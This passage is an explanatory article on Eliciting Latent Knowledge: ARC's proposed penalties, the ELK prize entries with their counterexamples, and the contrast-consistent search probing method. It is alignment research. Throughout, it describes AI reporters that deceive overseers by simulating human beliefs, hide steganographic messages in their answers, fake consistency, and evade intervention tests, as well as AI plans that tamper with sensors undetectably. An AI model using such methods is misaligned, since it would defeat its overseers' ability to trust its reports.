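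M is the real predictor and M′ is the best alternative the search finds. C is the size of a predictor plus a penalty for any implausible answers the reporter gives with it, and |R| is the size of the reporter. The first two terms cancel if the reporter gives plausible answers only with the real predictor, but their difference is large if it also gives plausible answers with a much simpler one.

This has some justification, because a dictionary that fits only one language contains a lot of information about that language. Similarly, the translator's parameters could also help describe the predictor, so that the two together take up little more space than the predictor alone.

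The breaker changes the human simulator so that it memorises what the predictor should look like and checks a randomly chosen part of the predictor before each answer. If that part is wrong, the reporter answers with nonsense; otherwise it simulates a human as before. This reporter works with only one predictor. It needs space to memorise that predictor, but hardly any extra computation.

How much that matters depends on P, the length of the predictor's shortest description. In the earlier example with 30 million nodes, the translator is 91 million bits long and the simulator 10 million. If P is 100 million bits, a simulator with the test has a penalty of about 110 million. A simulator without the test has about the same penalty, because a far simpler predictor would suit it. The translator now has the lower penalty, although it had a much higher one when the penalty was on length alone.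 If P is 1 million bits, the simulator's penalty is about 11 million, far below the translator's.

To a first approximation, the translator therefore has to be shorter than H + P, whereas a plain complexity penalty requires it to be shorter than H. This helps when the predictor has a long description, but only slightly in a world like the Game of Life, where the same few rules apply to every cell and P can be tiny however large the grid is.

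A realistic predictor would be less simple, because it would also need to know how the world is likely to start out, including everything it knows about human psychology. The authors doubt that this makes the penalty work. Both reporters capture how people answer questions, so both help equally to compress the predictor's knowledge of people. The translator would have to make up for its extra length by helping to compress other parts of the predictor.

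### Consistent answers

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two scenes have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the first is probably simulating a human. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

The ELK report gives an example of a subtler inconsistency. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. But some of its plans contain an innocent-looking step, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. X makes tampering much more likely, and the predictor accounts for this by putting the chance of tampering at 49%. Humans can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance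 at 1%.

Among plans that contain X, the predictor's video shows a safe-looking diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains each of those videos as a human would. To a human, a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each of them in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, because one is enough to explain the video. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases.

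The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and neither report tends to exclude the other. Even if the vault really did allow only one or the other, the simulator's answers would show a stronger negative correlation than the translator's. People could therefore penalise the suspicious correlation without understanding what X does.

This might also make the time penalty more effective. An ordinary human simulator processes each input separately. To look consistent, it might have to process other inputs too, and it couldn't predict which ones if developers chose the comparisons at random. Christiano and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that a weak examiner can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. The provers have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was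 asked, and the easiest way to do that may be to tell the truth.

The breaker answers that a reporter can learn to look consistent. It would start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them while still agreeing with the video. ARC suspects that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories.

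Such a strategy might be slow, because the reporter has to find out where humans are wrong, and the obvious way is to run the huge predictor many times. But the reporter might find enough of the errors by using a model only slightly better than the human's. If the human's model has size N, the better one might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. The reporter could then run the better model many times and still use less computation than the translator. Christiano and colleagues called their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and thought some check might still give the translator a large speed advantage. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, applies a much simpler consistency check to real language models.

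### What the authors still hoped for

None of the five penalties worked in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues thought several had made things harder for the human simulator. They had most hope for combining the penalties on time and on late activations with consistency checks, which might at least force a bad reporter to use direct translation somewhere inside itself. The reporter that the careful thief fools, for example, still looks for evidence about the diamond. It goes wrong because it also accepts evidence about what people will believe.

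If developers knew all such shortcuts, they could supply them during training, let the reporter learn the translation, and remove the shortcuts before using the reporter. Developers won't know the shortcuts in advance, so the authors proposed finding them with imitative generalization, a speculative method of searching for knowledge that people can use. People with AI assistance would try to do as well as possible on the penalised task, and the search would find whatever knowledge helped them, including the direct translator. They would then use the same knowledge to answer truthfully. The authors thought there was a less than 50% chance of making the penalties strong enough for this. The plan also requires the search to find useful knowledge as efficiently as gradient descent does.

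They had another idea for cases where the translator is long but the predictor is simple. A reporter might store only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor for something that fits. These facts could be much shorter than a full definition. But it is hard to describe what to search for in a way that excludes the human simulator, which fits the same facts.

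ARC was most excited about its vaguest approach, which was to penalise a reporter according to why its answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and both reporters' answers may fit this pattern. The direct translator's answers fit it because something in the predictor links the two facts, perhaps a strong connection between two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find plausible. If researchers could trace and compare these reasons, they could penalise the second kind. ARC had no good definition of a "reason" in 2021, and its later work on formal explanations is an attempt to supply one.

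Imperfect penalties might be useful in the meantime. Given a powerful AI with little warning, ARC would have trained many reporters with different combinations of penalties and rejected any plan if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where a human would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating a human. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing. ARC also expected the approach to fail for large models that run their own learning or planning processes.

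Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding *any* loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the end of 2021, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem. They were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a collection of technical ones, and they didn't think any known counterexample clearly captured a fundamental difficulty.

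However, the counterexamples may be harder to handle together than one at a time. ARC's contest rules combined them into a single hard case. In this case, the predictor is enormous but has a short description, and translating from it takes a great deal of computation. Inference in the human's model is easy, and it is sometimes clear what people will believe before it is clear what is true. Anyone who proposed a new penalty had to show that it worked in this case or that such a world was impossible.

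## The ELK prize: the proposals and what defeated them

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder and submit training strategies by 15 February. ARC, as the breaker, would try to defeat them. A strategy could win a prize without solving ELK. It earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker had to assume something new about the world to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also wanted the prizes to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute.

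ARC could add to the list of counterexamples during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, it might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries had to handle too. It also paid four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000).

### The case every entry had to handle

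The rules describe a hard case with nine features. "People" here includes any AI assistants they can afford to train.

- Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complex.
- The human's model of the world is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin.
- The predictor's model is arbitrarily large, and each human concept depends on a constant fraction of it, so translation can take any amount of computation.
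- The human simulator can easily answer any question that a human questioner thinks of, and does so as well as the direct translator.
- It is sometimes possible to predict what people will believe before working out what is true.
- The predictor's huge model has a short description, shorter than the human's model.
- Some sequences of actions lead to tampering that the predictor foresees but that looks innocent to people.
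- After the tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it, for example because the camera now shows only a convincing simulation.
- Those sequences have nothing recognisable in common with sequences that lead to visible tampering, and changing their later steps doesn't make the tampering visible.

Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other. ARC warned them that the breaker would often assume "you get what you train for". If a strategy trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker imagines a model that gives whatever answers minimise that loss, true or not.

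### The winners

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before 14 January. ARC awarded $70,000 for them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. In a comment on the post, Dalrymple said that an earlier comment by Scott Viteri had made him about twice as likely to have his own idea, so he had suggested that ARC give a quarter of his prize to Viteri. Viteri then won $10,000 for a full proposal.

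By the end, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was therefore about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. It named these people for the main families of winning ideas:

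| Idea | Entrants |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
| Require continuous answers | Sam Marks |
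| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter uses | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Give the reporter only a compressed summary | "P"; Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer |
| Use the reporter to change the predictor's state | Abram Demski |
| Grow the reporter along with the predictor | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |

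### Answers that another AI can use

When two scenes have identical footage but the diamond is missing from only one, the direct translator gives different answers for the two scenes, while the human simulator gives the same answers for both. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's state changes slightly.

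But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers at random. It can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a human would consider possible after seeing the footage, and then describe that world. This takes little compute if simulating a human does, which was already a premise of the contest, so the best of these entries received only honorable mentions.

The more successful entries rewarded *useful* variation. They add an auxiliary model that reads the reporter's answers and tries to do something with them, most often to guess the predictor's activations. One way to write the penalty is

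Ω(R) = −E[log Q(z | A)]

where z is the predictor's state, A is the set of answers that reporter R gives, and Q(z | A) is the probability that the auxiliary model assigns to that state after reading them. E is the average over many scenes. The penalty is low if the answers make the state easy to guess. In other versions, the auxiliary model predicts future footage or performs a physical task, such as tampering with the sensors or defending them.

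The auxiliary model should have limited computation. Random-looking answers may contain a lot of information about the state, but extracting it could be infeasible, whereas a true statement about where the diamond is helps immediately.

However, the reporter can also help the auxiliary model by hiding messages in its answers (steganography). It might answer "the diamond is on the pedestal" for one state and "on the pedestal is the diamond" for another. Both mean the same thing to people, but the choice of wording gives the auxiliary model one bit of information. Ten such choices can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. The reporter can also take questions that people can't answer and choose "yes" or "no" according to a code. If the true answer is "yes" 90% of the time, an honest answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average, while a coded one can convey a full bit, so the penalty favours the coded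 answer.

ARC thinks channels like these are essentially always available, so it also gave only honorable mentions to proposals that they defeated. The prize-winning versions tried to close the channels. Some removed differences in wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. To send a message, the reporter would then have to choose an entire world that a human would find plausible and from which the auxiliary model could decode the message, which might take far too much computation.

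To defeat these versions, the breaker has to assume that it doesn't. Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, might vary without affecting any others. Developers could avoid questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but tampering creates similar freedom inside it. Once people suspect that the camera is unreliable, many different accounts of what is in the room fit the footage. The reporter then answers even "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" in whichever way conveys the most information.

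ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes on that basis. Nobody showed that such a code would be efficient in a realistic case, so these proposals might still work in practice despite the counterexample.

Some entrants instead wanted the answers to be useful to a person, for example in predicting later footage. This is worse, because the human simulator has already predicted the footage. It describes a world that fits that footage and works the way people expect, so people who believe the description will predict the footage well.

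### Small changes and sudden answers

Marks proposed that a reporter's answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the undisturbed room. In the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and in each later attempt it takes half as long as in the one before. It takes about 4 milliseconds in the ninth attempt and about 2 in the tenth. Suppose the tenth is the first attempt in which the screen goes up fast enough to fit entirely between two frames.

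The theft is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator reports it gone in the first nine attempts but present in the tenth. The world determines the footage, and the simulator works backwards from the footage to the world, which amounts to inverting a function. A function can be continuous, meaning roughly that small changes to its input make only small changes to its output, while its inverse may not be.

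Developers could use this difference by comparing scenes for which the predictor's states are close together:

Ω(R) = average of d(R(z), R(z′)) over pairs with ‖z − z′‖ < ε

Here z and z′ are the two states, ε is the largest distance at which they still count as close, and d measures how much the reporter's answers differ. The comparison would use questions whose answers should change gradually, such as the positions of objects.

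This works only if similar states represent similar worlds. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Its states for "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is not in the room" might be almost identical, because the sentences differ by one word. The direct translator has to give opposite answers for these states, so it incurs a large penalty, and a human simulator can easily get a smaller one.

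Developers might try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring its state to change gradually over time. It's unclear whether such a representation always exists. Even if it does, the world can change suddenly. A slightly faster ball might clear a wall it would otherwise have hit and end up somewhere completely different a few seconds later. An honest reporter has to describe that jump. ARC allowed that some other definition of continuity might still favour the direct translator, but it hadn't found one.

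### Limiting what the reporter can read

The ELK report's penalty on late activations relies on the human simulator needing the predicted footage, and entrants looked for other ways to exploit this. Some penalised the number of activations the reporter reads. Others trained a "reconstructor" to predict the footage from the same activations and penalised the reporter whenever the reconstructor succeeded. Entrants also proposed making the reporter do much of its work after seeing only a small part of the predictor, or giving different reporters random parts of it in the hope that some would be honest.

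If the reporter chooses which activations to read as it runs, it can take the same shortcut as in the report's example of the careful thief. Developers could instead fix a small set of activations for each question. But a predictor might keep a list of facts in its own internal language, adding them in the order it detects them. The diamond's position could then be stored almost anywhere, so the reporter would have to search for it, and developers would again have to let the reporter choose which activations to read.

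Random selections of activations help only if some contain enough for direct translation but not for human simulation. If human simulation needs far fewer activations, almost every selection large enough for direct translation will also be large enough for human simulation.

Jermyn and Schiefer, and the entrant called P, proposed compressing the predictor's state instead. A separate model summarizes the state so that the reporter can answer a large set of questions from the summary, but a reconstructor can't recover the footage from it. Astral Codex Ten describes a version in which developers remove information until a known human simulator can no longer answer the questions, then check whether the reporter still can.

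The breaker replies that the compressor itself could simulate a human. It would work out the probability P_H(w) that a human would assign to each possible set w of answers to S, and give likelier sets shorter codes, ideally about −log₂ P_H(w) bits long. The summary would then reveal nothing beyond the encoded answers and would contain all the human's mistakes. It would also be much shorter than an honest summary, because it would leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

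Astral Codex Ten calls this scheme "heroically perverse", and it may well be infeasible. The simplest method has to go through every possible set of answers, and 30 yes-or-no questions already have more than a billion. ARC knew of efficient approximations in some settings, but assuming that one is always available adds further pessimism. ARC thought that compression did make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. In practice, it expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

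### Intervening on the predictor

Demski's approach tests what happens when developers use the reporter to change what the predictor "believes". It has four steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene and picks an answer to change, for example by asking what would happen if the diamond weren't on the pedestal.
2. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
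3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the altered part of its state.
4. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether its answers make sense together.

If the reporter reads the diamond's position from the part of the predictor that represents it, changing that part should have sensible consequences. This idea is easiest to apply when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but a predictor that keeps an internal list of facts has no such set.

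Without that, a bad reporter can pass the test. It monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If the signal looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message such as "imagine that the diamond is missing", and answers as a human imagining that would. The algorithm will alter the signal because this takes a much smaller change than realistically altering the predictor's model of the vault. The answers then look sensible even though the intervention didn't change what the predictor knows about the diamond.

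### Growing the reporter with the predictor

Another group of entrants proposed starting with a predictor so simple that translating from it was easier than simulating a human. They would then train a series of more powerful predictors, M₁ to M_N, each with its own reporter, R₁ to R_N. They would penalize the difference between one reporter and the next instead of the length of the whole reporter. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a larger change.

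Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million bits to specify, and each new predictor requires a 1-million-bit change to the translator. Updating the translator then always takes fewer bits than switching to a simulator, even once the translator has grown far beyond 10 million bits in total.

The breaker imagines a predictor that begins to model the world in a completely different way, as when someone who has modelled the Game of Life cell by cell starts to think in terms of gliders. At first the new method might contribute only 1% to the predictions, but the translator needs a new set of definitions for it. If those definitions take 90 million bits, adding a 10-million-bit human simulator for that part is simpler. The resulting hybrid could be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate a human for the rest.

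A builder might hope that the predictor contains a translation between the two methods, which the reporter could reuse. ARC answered that the predictor might improve more by using the same resources for the new method, until that method replaced the old one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, has a related objection to ELK as a whole. He expects an AI's abilities to increase suddenly, perhaps through learning that gradient descent doesn't directly produce. The AI might then invent concepts that its reporter can't interpret. If the reporter became equally capable at the same moment, developers would again have to work out how to keep it honest. Soares's objection depends on how AI systems actually develop, whereas the breaker needs only one plausible case to defeat a proposal.

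### A collaborator that thinks like a human

In the last family of proposals, an honest reporter can save the predictor work. The predictor runs for a while, and the reporter translates its state into human concepts. A second AI, which is very good at reasoning with those concepts, works out what follows. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the prediction. A direct translator could save a lot of computation this way, but a human simulator would save none, because it would already have done the second AI's reasoning itself.

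But there may be better ways to use a collaborator. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some calculation C. The reporter could describe a room in which a computer is running C, and say that everything depends on its output. The collaborator would then compute C, which would be very useful to the predictor, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

### Entries that known counterexamples defeated

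Some entrants tried to recognise the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour, for instance by checking how easily another model could use the reporter's activations to predict what people do. The breaker responds with a simulator scrambled to hide this resemblance. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be obfuscated so that others can run it but learn essentially nothing useful from its code, and much weaker scrambling would defeat the entries ARC received. If simulation is far simpler than translation, a scrambled simulator can still be simpler than a translator.

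Others hoped to train a model on the judgments of increasingly capable evaluators, H(1) to H(N), and have it extrapolate to where the series was heading. But the model might learn to imitate some later evaluator H(M), who is better than anyone in the training data but still misses some tampering. If each label comes with its evaluator's number, the model can learn how the judgments depend on that number, but it may behave badly when developers give it a number far outside its training range.

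Training several reporters and selecting those that agree helps only if some of them are honest, and human simulators can also agree with each other. One contestant asked whether people could inspect the trained reporters and pick out the honest one. ARC replied that it would consider the problem more or less solved if anyone could do that, but the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

Entrants also suggested training models in simulated worlds, where developers know the truth about everything. ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough for honesty learned in them to carry over to the real world. Developers could use AI to generate better simulations, but they would then need to elicit the latent knowledge of the AI that generated them.

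The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* deals with extra sensors and experiments, which several people had suggested before the contest. Developers could show the people labeling the scenes footage from a second set of cameras that the predictor never trains on. But the reporter might guess where those cameras are, predict what they show, and simulate a human who sees all the footage. Developers could also train a model to predict the readings of any sensor they describe, including imaginary ones. Because that model would have learned only from real sensors, it might treat the description of an imaginary one as a sign that something strange had happened to its data. Even if it correctly predicted what the sensor would show if it existed, those readings might come from a sensor that the vault's AI had found and tampered with.

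One early prize winner wasn't convinced, arguing that there are only so many kinds of physical signal to measure, so AI could help people cover nearly all of them. The winner asked for a concrete example of tampering that no small combination of sensors would detect.

Experiments after the fact have a different weakness. An experiment that an AI proposes to reveal tampering might itself do the tampering. Developers might therefore trust only short experiments, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that undoing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. A 10-step experiment would then reveal 200 steps of tampering, but revealing 3,100 steps would take 300. That is longer than the 200 steps needed to tamper with an untouched vault, so the more thoroughly compromised vault would look safer than a normal one.

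Dangerous plans may not resemble plans that lead to visible tampering. For example, an AI could commit itself to its next 50,000 actions and install a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Changing one action would then stop the tampering instead of exposing it. ARC claimed only that such failures are possible and didn't estimate how likely they are.

### What contestants doubted

Some people thought ARC was asking for too much. One contestant argued that a breaker can dismiss any solution unless the builder may specify what kind of AI it is for. ARC wanted strategies that would work for roughly any design, but said it would still be interested in one limited to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

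Another contestant proposed rewarding the predictor for thinking in human concepts. ARC rejected this because it might make the predictor much less efficient, and the contestant asked why penalties on the reporter were any different. ARC replied that the reporter should take much less compute to train. If it takes 10% as much as the predictor, doubling that adds only another 10%, whereas forcing the predictor to use less efficient concepts could impair everything it does.

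Someone else asked for a strategy that solved ELK but needed too much computation to be practical, which would show that the standard could be met. ARC didn't have one. It suspected that helping people understand more would fail even with unlimited computation, though the counterexamples became stranger and less clear. ARC said that a strategy whose only problem was the amount of computation it needed would probably be most of the way to a full solution.

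ARC had argued that a reporter could fake consistency with a model only twice the size of the human's. One contestant asked why such a model would find most of the human's errors when the predictor was a trillion times larger. ARC answered that the biggest errors cause the most suspicious correlations, and that a slightly better model would probably find those errors. It was less sure what would happen if someone designed a check on which the direct translator always looked the most consistent, and said it would be excited to see such a check.

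### How much was new

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. The overlap suggests that ARC hadn't overlooked an obvious solution. It is weaker evidence that no solution exists, because the entrants had all started from the same report and its list of promising directions.

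In April 2022 Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, summed up about nine months of work in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't found any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and expected ARC to keep trying until it found a basic reason why the problem was impossible or went a long time without progress.

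## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth without labels

While ARC worked on paper to find a strategy that would work even in the worst case, other researchers tried to extract knowledge from existing language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was the first widely discussed attempt. It introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without labels. The paper mentions ELK as a similar problem, but it focuses on what works on current models.

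Either a clear statement or its negation is true, but not both, even when nobody knows which. CCS relies on this fact instead of labels, which a human simulator can match. The consistency penalty in ARC's 2021 report used a related idea.

### How the probe learns

The method has six steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". Nobody records which of the two is true.
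2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The researchers usually take them from the last layer, at the last word or piece of a word.
3. Normalise the two sets separately. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each φ(x⁺), and the average of all the "No" activations from each φ(x⁻).
4. Train a linear probe that turns the normalised activations into a probability, p(x), that the text is true. The language model itself doesn't change.
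5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85.
6. Settle which end of the probe's scale means "true", because the training leaves this open.

The third step, normalisation, prevents a probe from achieving consistency just by detecting the last word of each text. The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Without normalisation, a probe could give probability one to every text that ends in "Yes" and zero to every text that ends in "No". Its outputs would be perfectly consistent, but it would answer "Yes" to every question.

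Suppose that one activation is 10 for texts that end in "Yes" and 0 for texts that end in "No", and that it is 1 higher if the text is true. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the average is 10.5 for the first set and 0.5 for the second. Subtracting each set's average leaves 0.5 for every true text and −0.5 for every false one, whatever its last word. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but this matters less.

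In the fourth step, gradient descent adjusts the probe to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and it grows as they move away from that. The second term measures confidence, and is zero only when the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of zero. Here is the loss for three pairs of outputs:

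| Outputs | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both high | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe could reduce the consistency term alone to zero by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence term alone by always outputting 0. Adding the terms rules out both solutions, because a probe that ignores its input can then get the loss no lower than 0.2, by always outputting 0.4. To do better, it has to distinguish between the two texts.

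The loss doesn't specify which text should get the high probability. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so a probe that calls every true statement false does as well as one that gets everything right. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers for each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

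They describe a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, so the group that the joint statement falls into is the false one. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

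### Accuracy without labels

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a news story, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, choosing the more plausible ending to a story, and answering questions about everyday physical knowledge. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways.

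They compared CCS with the model's own answers and with an ordinary probe trained on labels. To get the model's own answer, they checked which of the two options it considered more probable, without showing it any solved examples (zero-shot answering). Some models strongly favour one option, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each option won half the time, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They treated the supervised probe as a ceiling. These are the average accuracies over all datasets and phrasings:

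| Model | Zero-shot, adjusted | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the model's own answers by four percentage points on average, which is about a quarter of the gap between those answers and the supervised probe. The gain was uneven across models, and without T5 it would be slightly less than two points. CCS was also less sensitive to how the researchers phrased a task. The standard deviation of its accuracy across phrasings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted zero-shot answers.

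A probe might do well by learning some quirk of one dataset. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests the probe picks up something many tasks share.

They also looked for a case in which CCS could find information that the model's outputs didn't provide. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it reviews with no words missing, and put the answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end. On Amazon reviews, the best guess they could extract from the model's outputs was right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7%.

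Two simpler methods did almost as well as CCS without using its loss. Both start from the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. The first finds the direction along which these differences vary most and splits the pairs at zero. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%. The second looks for a direction along which the differences form two well-separated clusters, and it averaged 70.2%. The researchers concluded that truth is often a prominent feature of the activations and therefore easy to find. The result also suggests that much of the success comes from how they construct the pairs, and later critics questioned whether the prominent feature is truth.

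### Prompts that mislead the model

The experiment closest to ELK tried to make a model give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each task, in which, for example, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so it might answer the next question wrongly too.

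Most of the models' answers barely changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe could apparently still read the right answers from the activations when the model was giving more wrong ones.

This result has several caveats. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the effect may simply come from the text being unfamiliar. After the absurd prefix, many of the words to which the model gave the highest probability were unrelated to the question. The result also depends on which part of the model CCS reads. In UnifiedQA, CCS withstood the prefix when it read the encoder, which processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it read the decoder, which produces the output. On DeBERTa, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS by about three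 points and that of the model's own answers by less than one.

None of the models had an incentive to deceive. Burns and colleagues knew of no existing setup in which a model actively lied, and proposed lie detection as a good test of CCS once someone had built such a setup.

### Burns's case for the approach

In a companion post, Burns explained how the method might fit into a plan for aligning systems too capable for people to check. A method without labels is applied the same way to questions people can answer and questions they can't, so success on the first kind is some evidence that it will succeed on the second. The same isn't true of a method that needs people to supply the answers.

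Burns thought it should be possible to find truth this way for three reasons. First, representing whether a text is accurate helps a language model predict the next words, because a text that starts accurately will probably continue that way. Second, neural networks often represent useful features simply, such as by a single direction in activation space. Third, truth has a logical structure that very few other features are likely to share. The sentiment of a sentence, for example, doesn't have to obey the rules of logic.

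What a human would believe is one of the few features that could have the same structure. Burns acknowledged this problem and guessed that current models might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". A future model might represent both that and its own view. The paper doesn't try to distinguish the two, and its datasets couldn't have been used to do so, because people had supplied the answer to every question.

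Burns proposed handling this in two stages. Developers would first search for every feature with a low CCS loss, for instance by finding one and then looking for another that isn't correlated with it. Burns expected to find only a handful, since a model has little reason to represent what, say, Bill Gates in particular would think of each sentence. Developers would then choose among the candidates, which would take only ten bits of information even if there were 1,024 of them.

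They would then choose between the candidates without using labels. On a question that only the model can answer, a feature for human opinion should be near one half, because people don't know, while a feature for the model's own belief should be close to zero or one. Burns also considered a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its lies might be easier to predict from its own representations than from an honest AI's. Burns presented this as a rough sketch that depended on several tentative hypotheses.

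*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported a different method that uses no labels. Burns also worked on it. The method was competitive with training on human labels on common misconceptions, mathematics and judgments of helpfulness, which are again tasks for which human labels exist.

### The part of ELK that CCS would solve

In ELK's terms, the probe is a reporter for yes-or-no questions. CCS could train such a reporter without human answers, even on scenes that nobody can judge. Because training would use no labels, it also couldn't reward a human simulator for matching wrong ones.

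But the CCS loss alone can't distinguish between the two reporters. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the camera still shows it on its pedestal. For "the diamond is in the room" and its negation, the direct translator might output 0.1 and 0.9, and the human simulator 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a loss of 0.01. So CCS would give developers candidate reporters, and they would need something like Burns's second stage to pick the right one.

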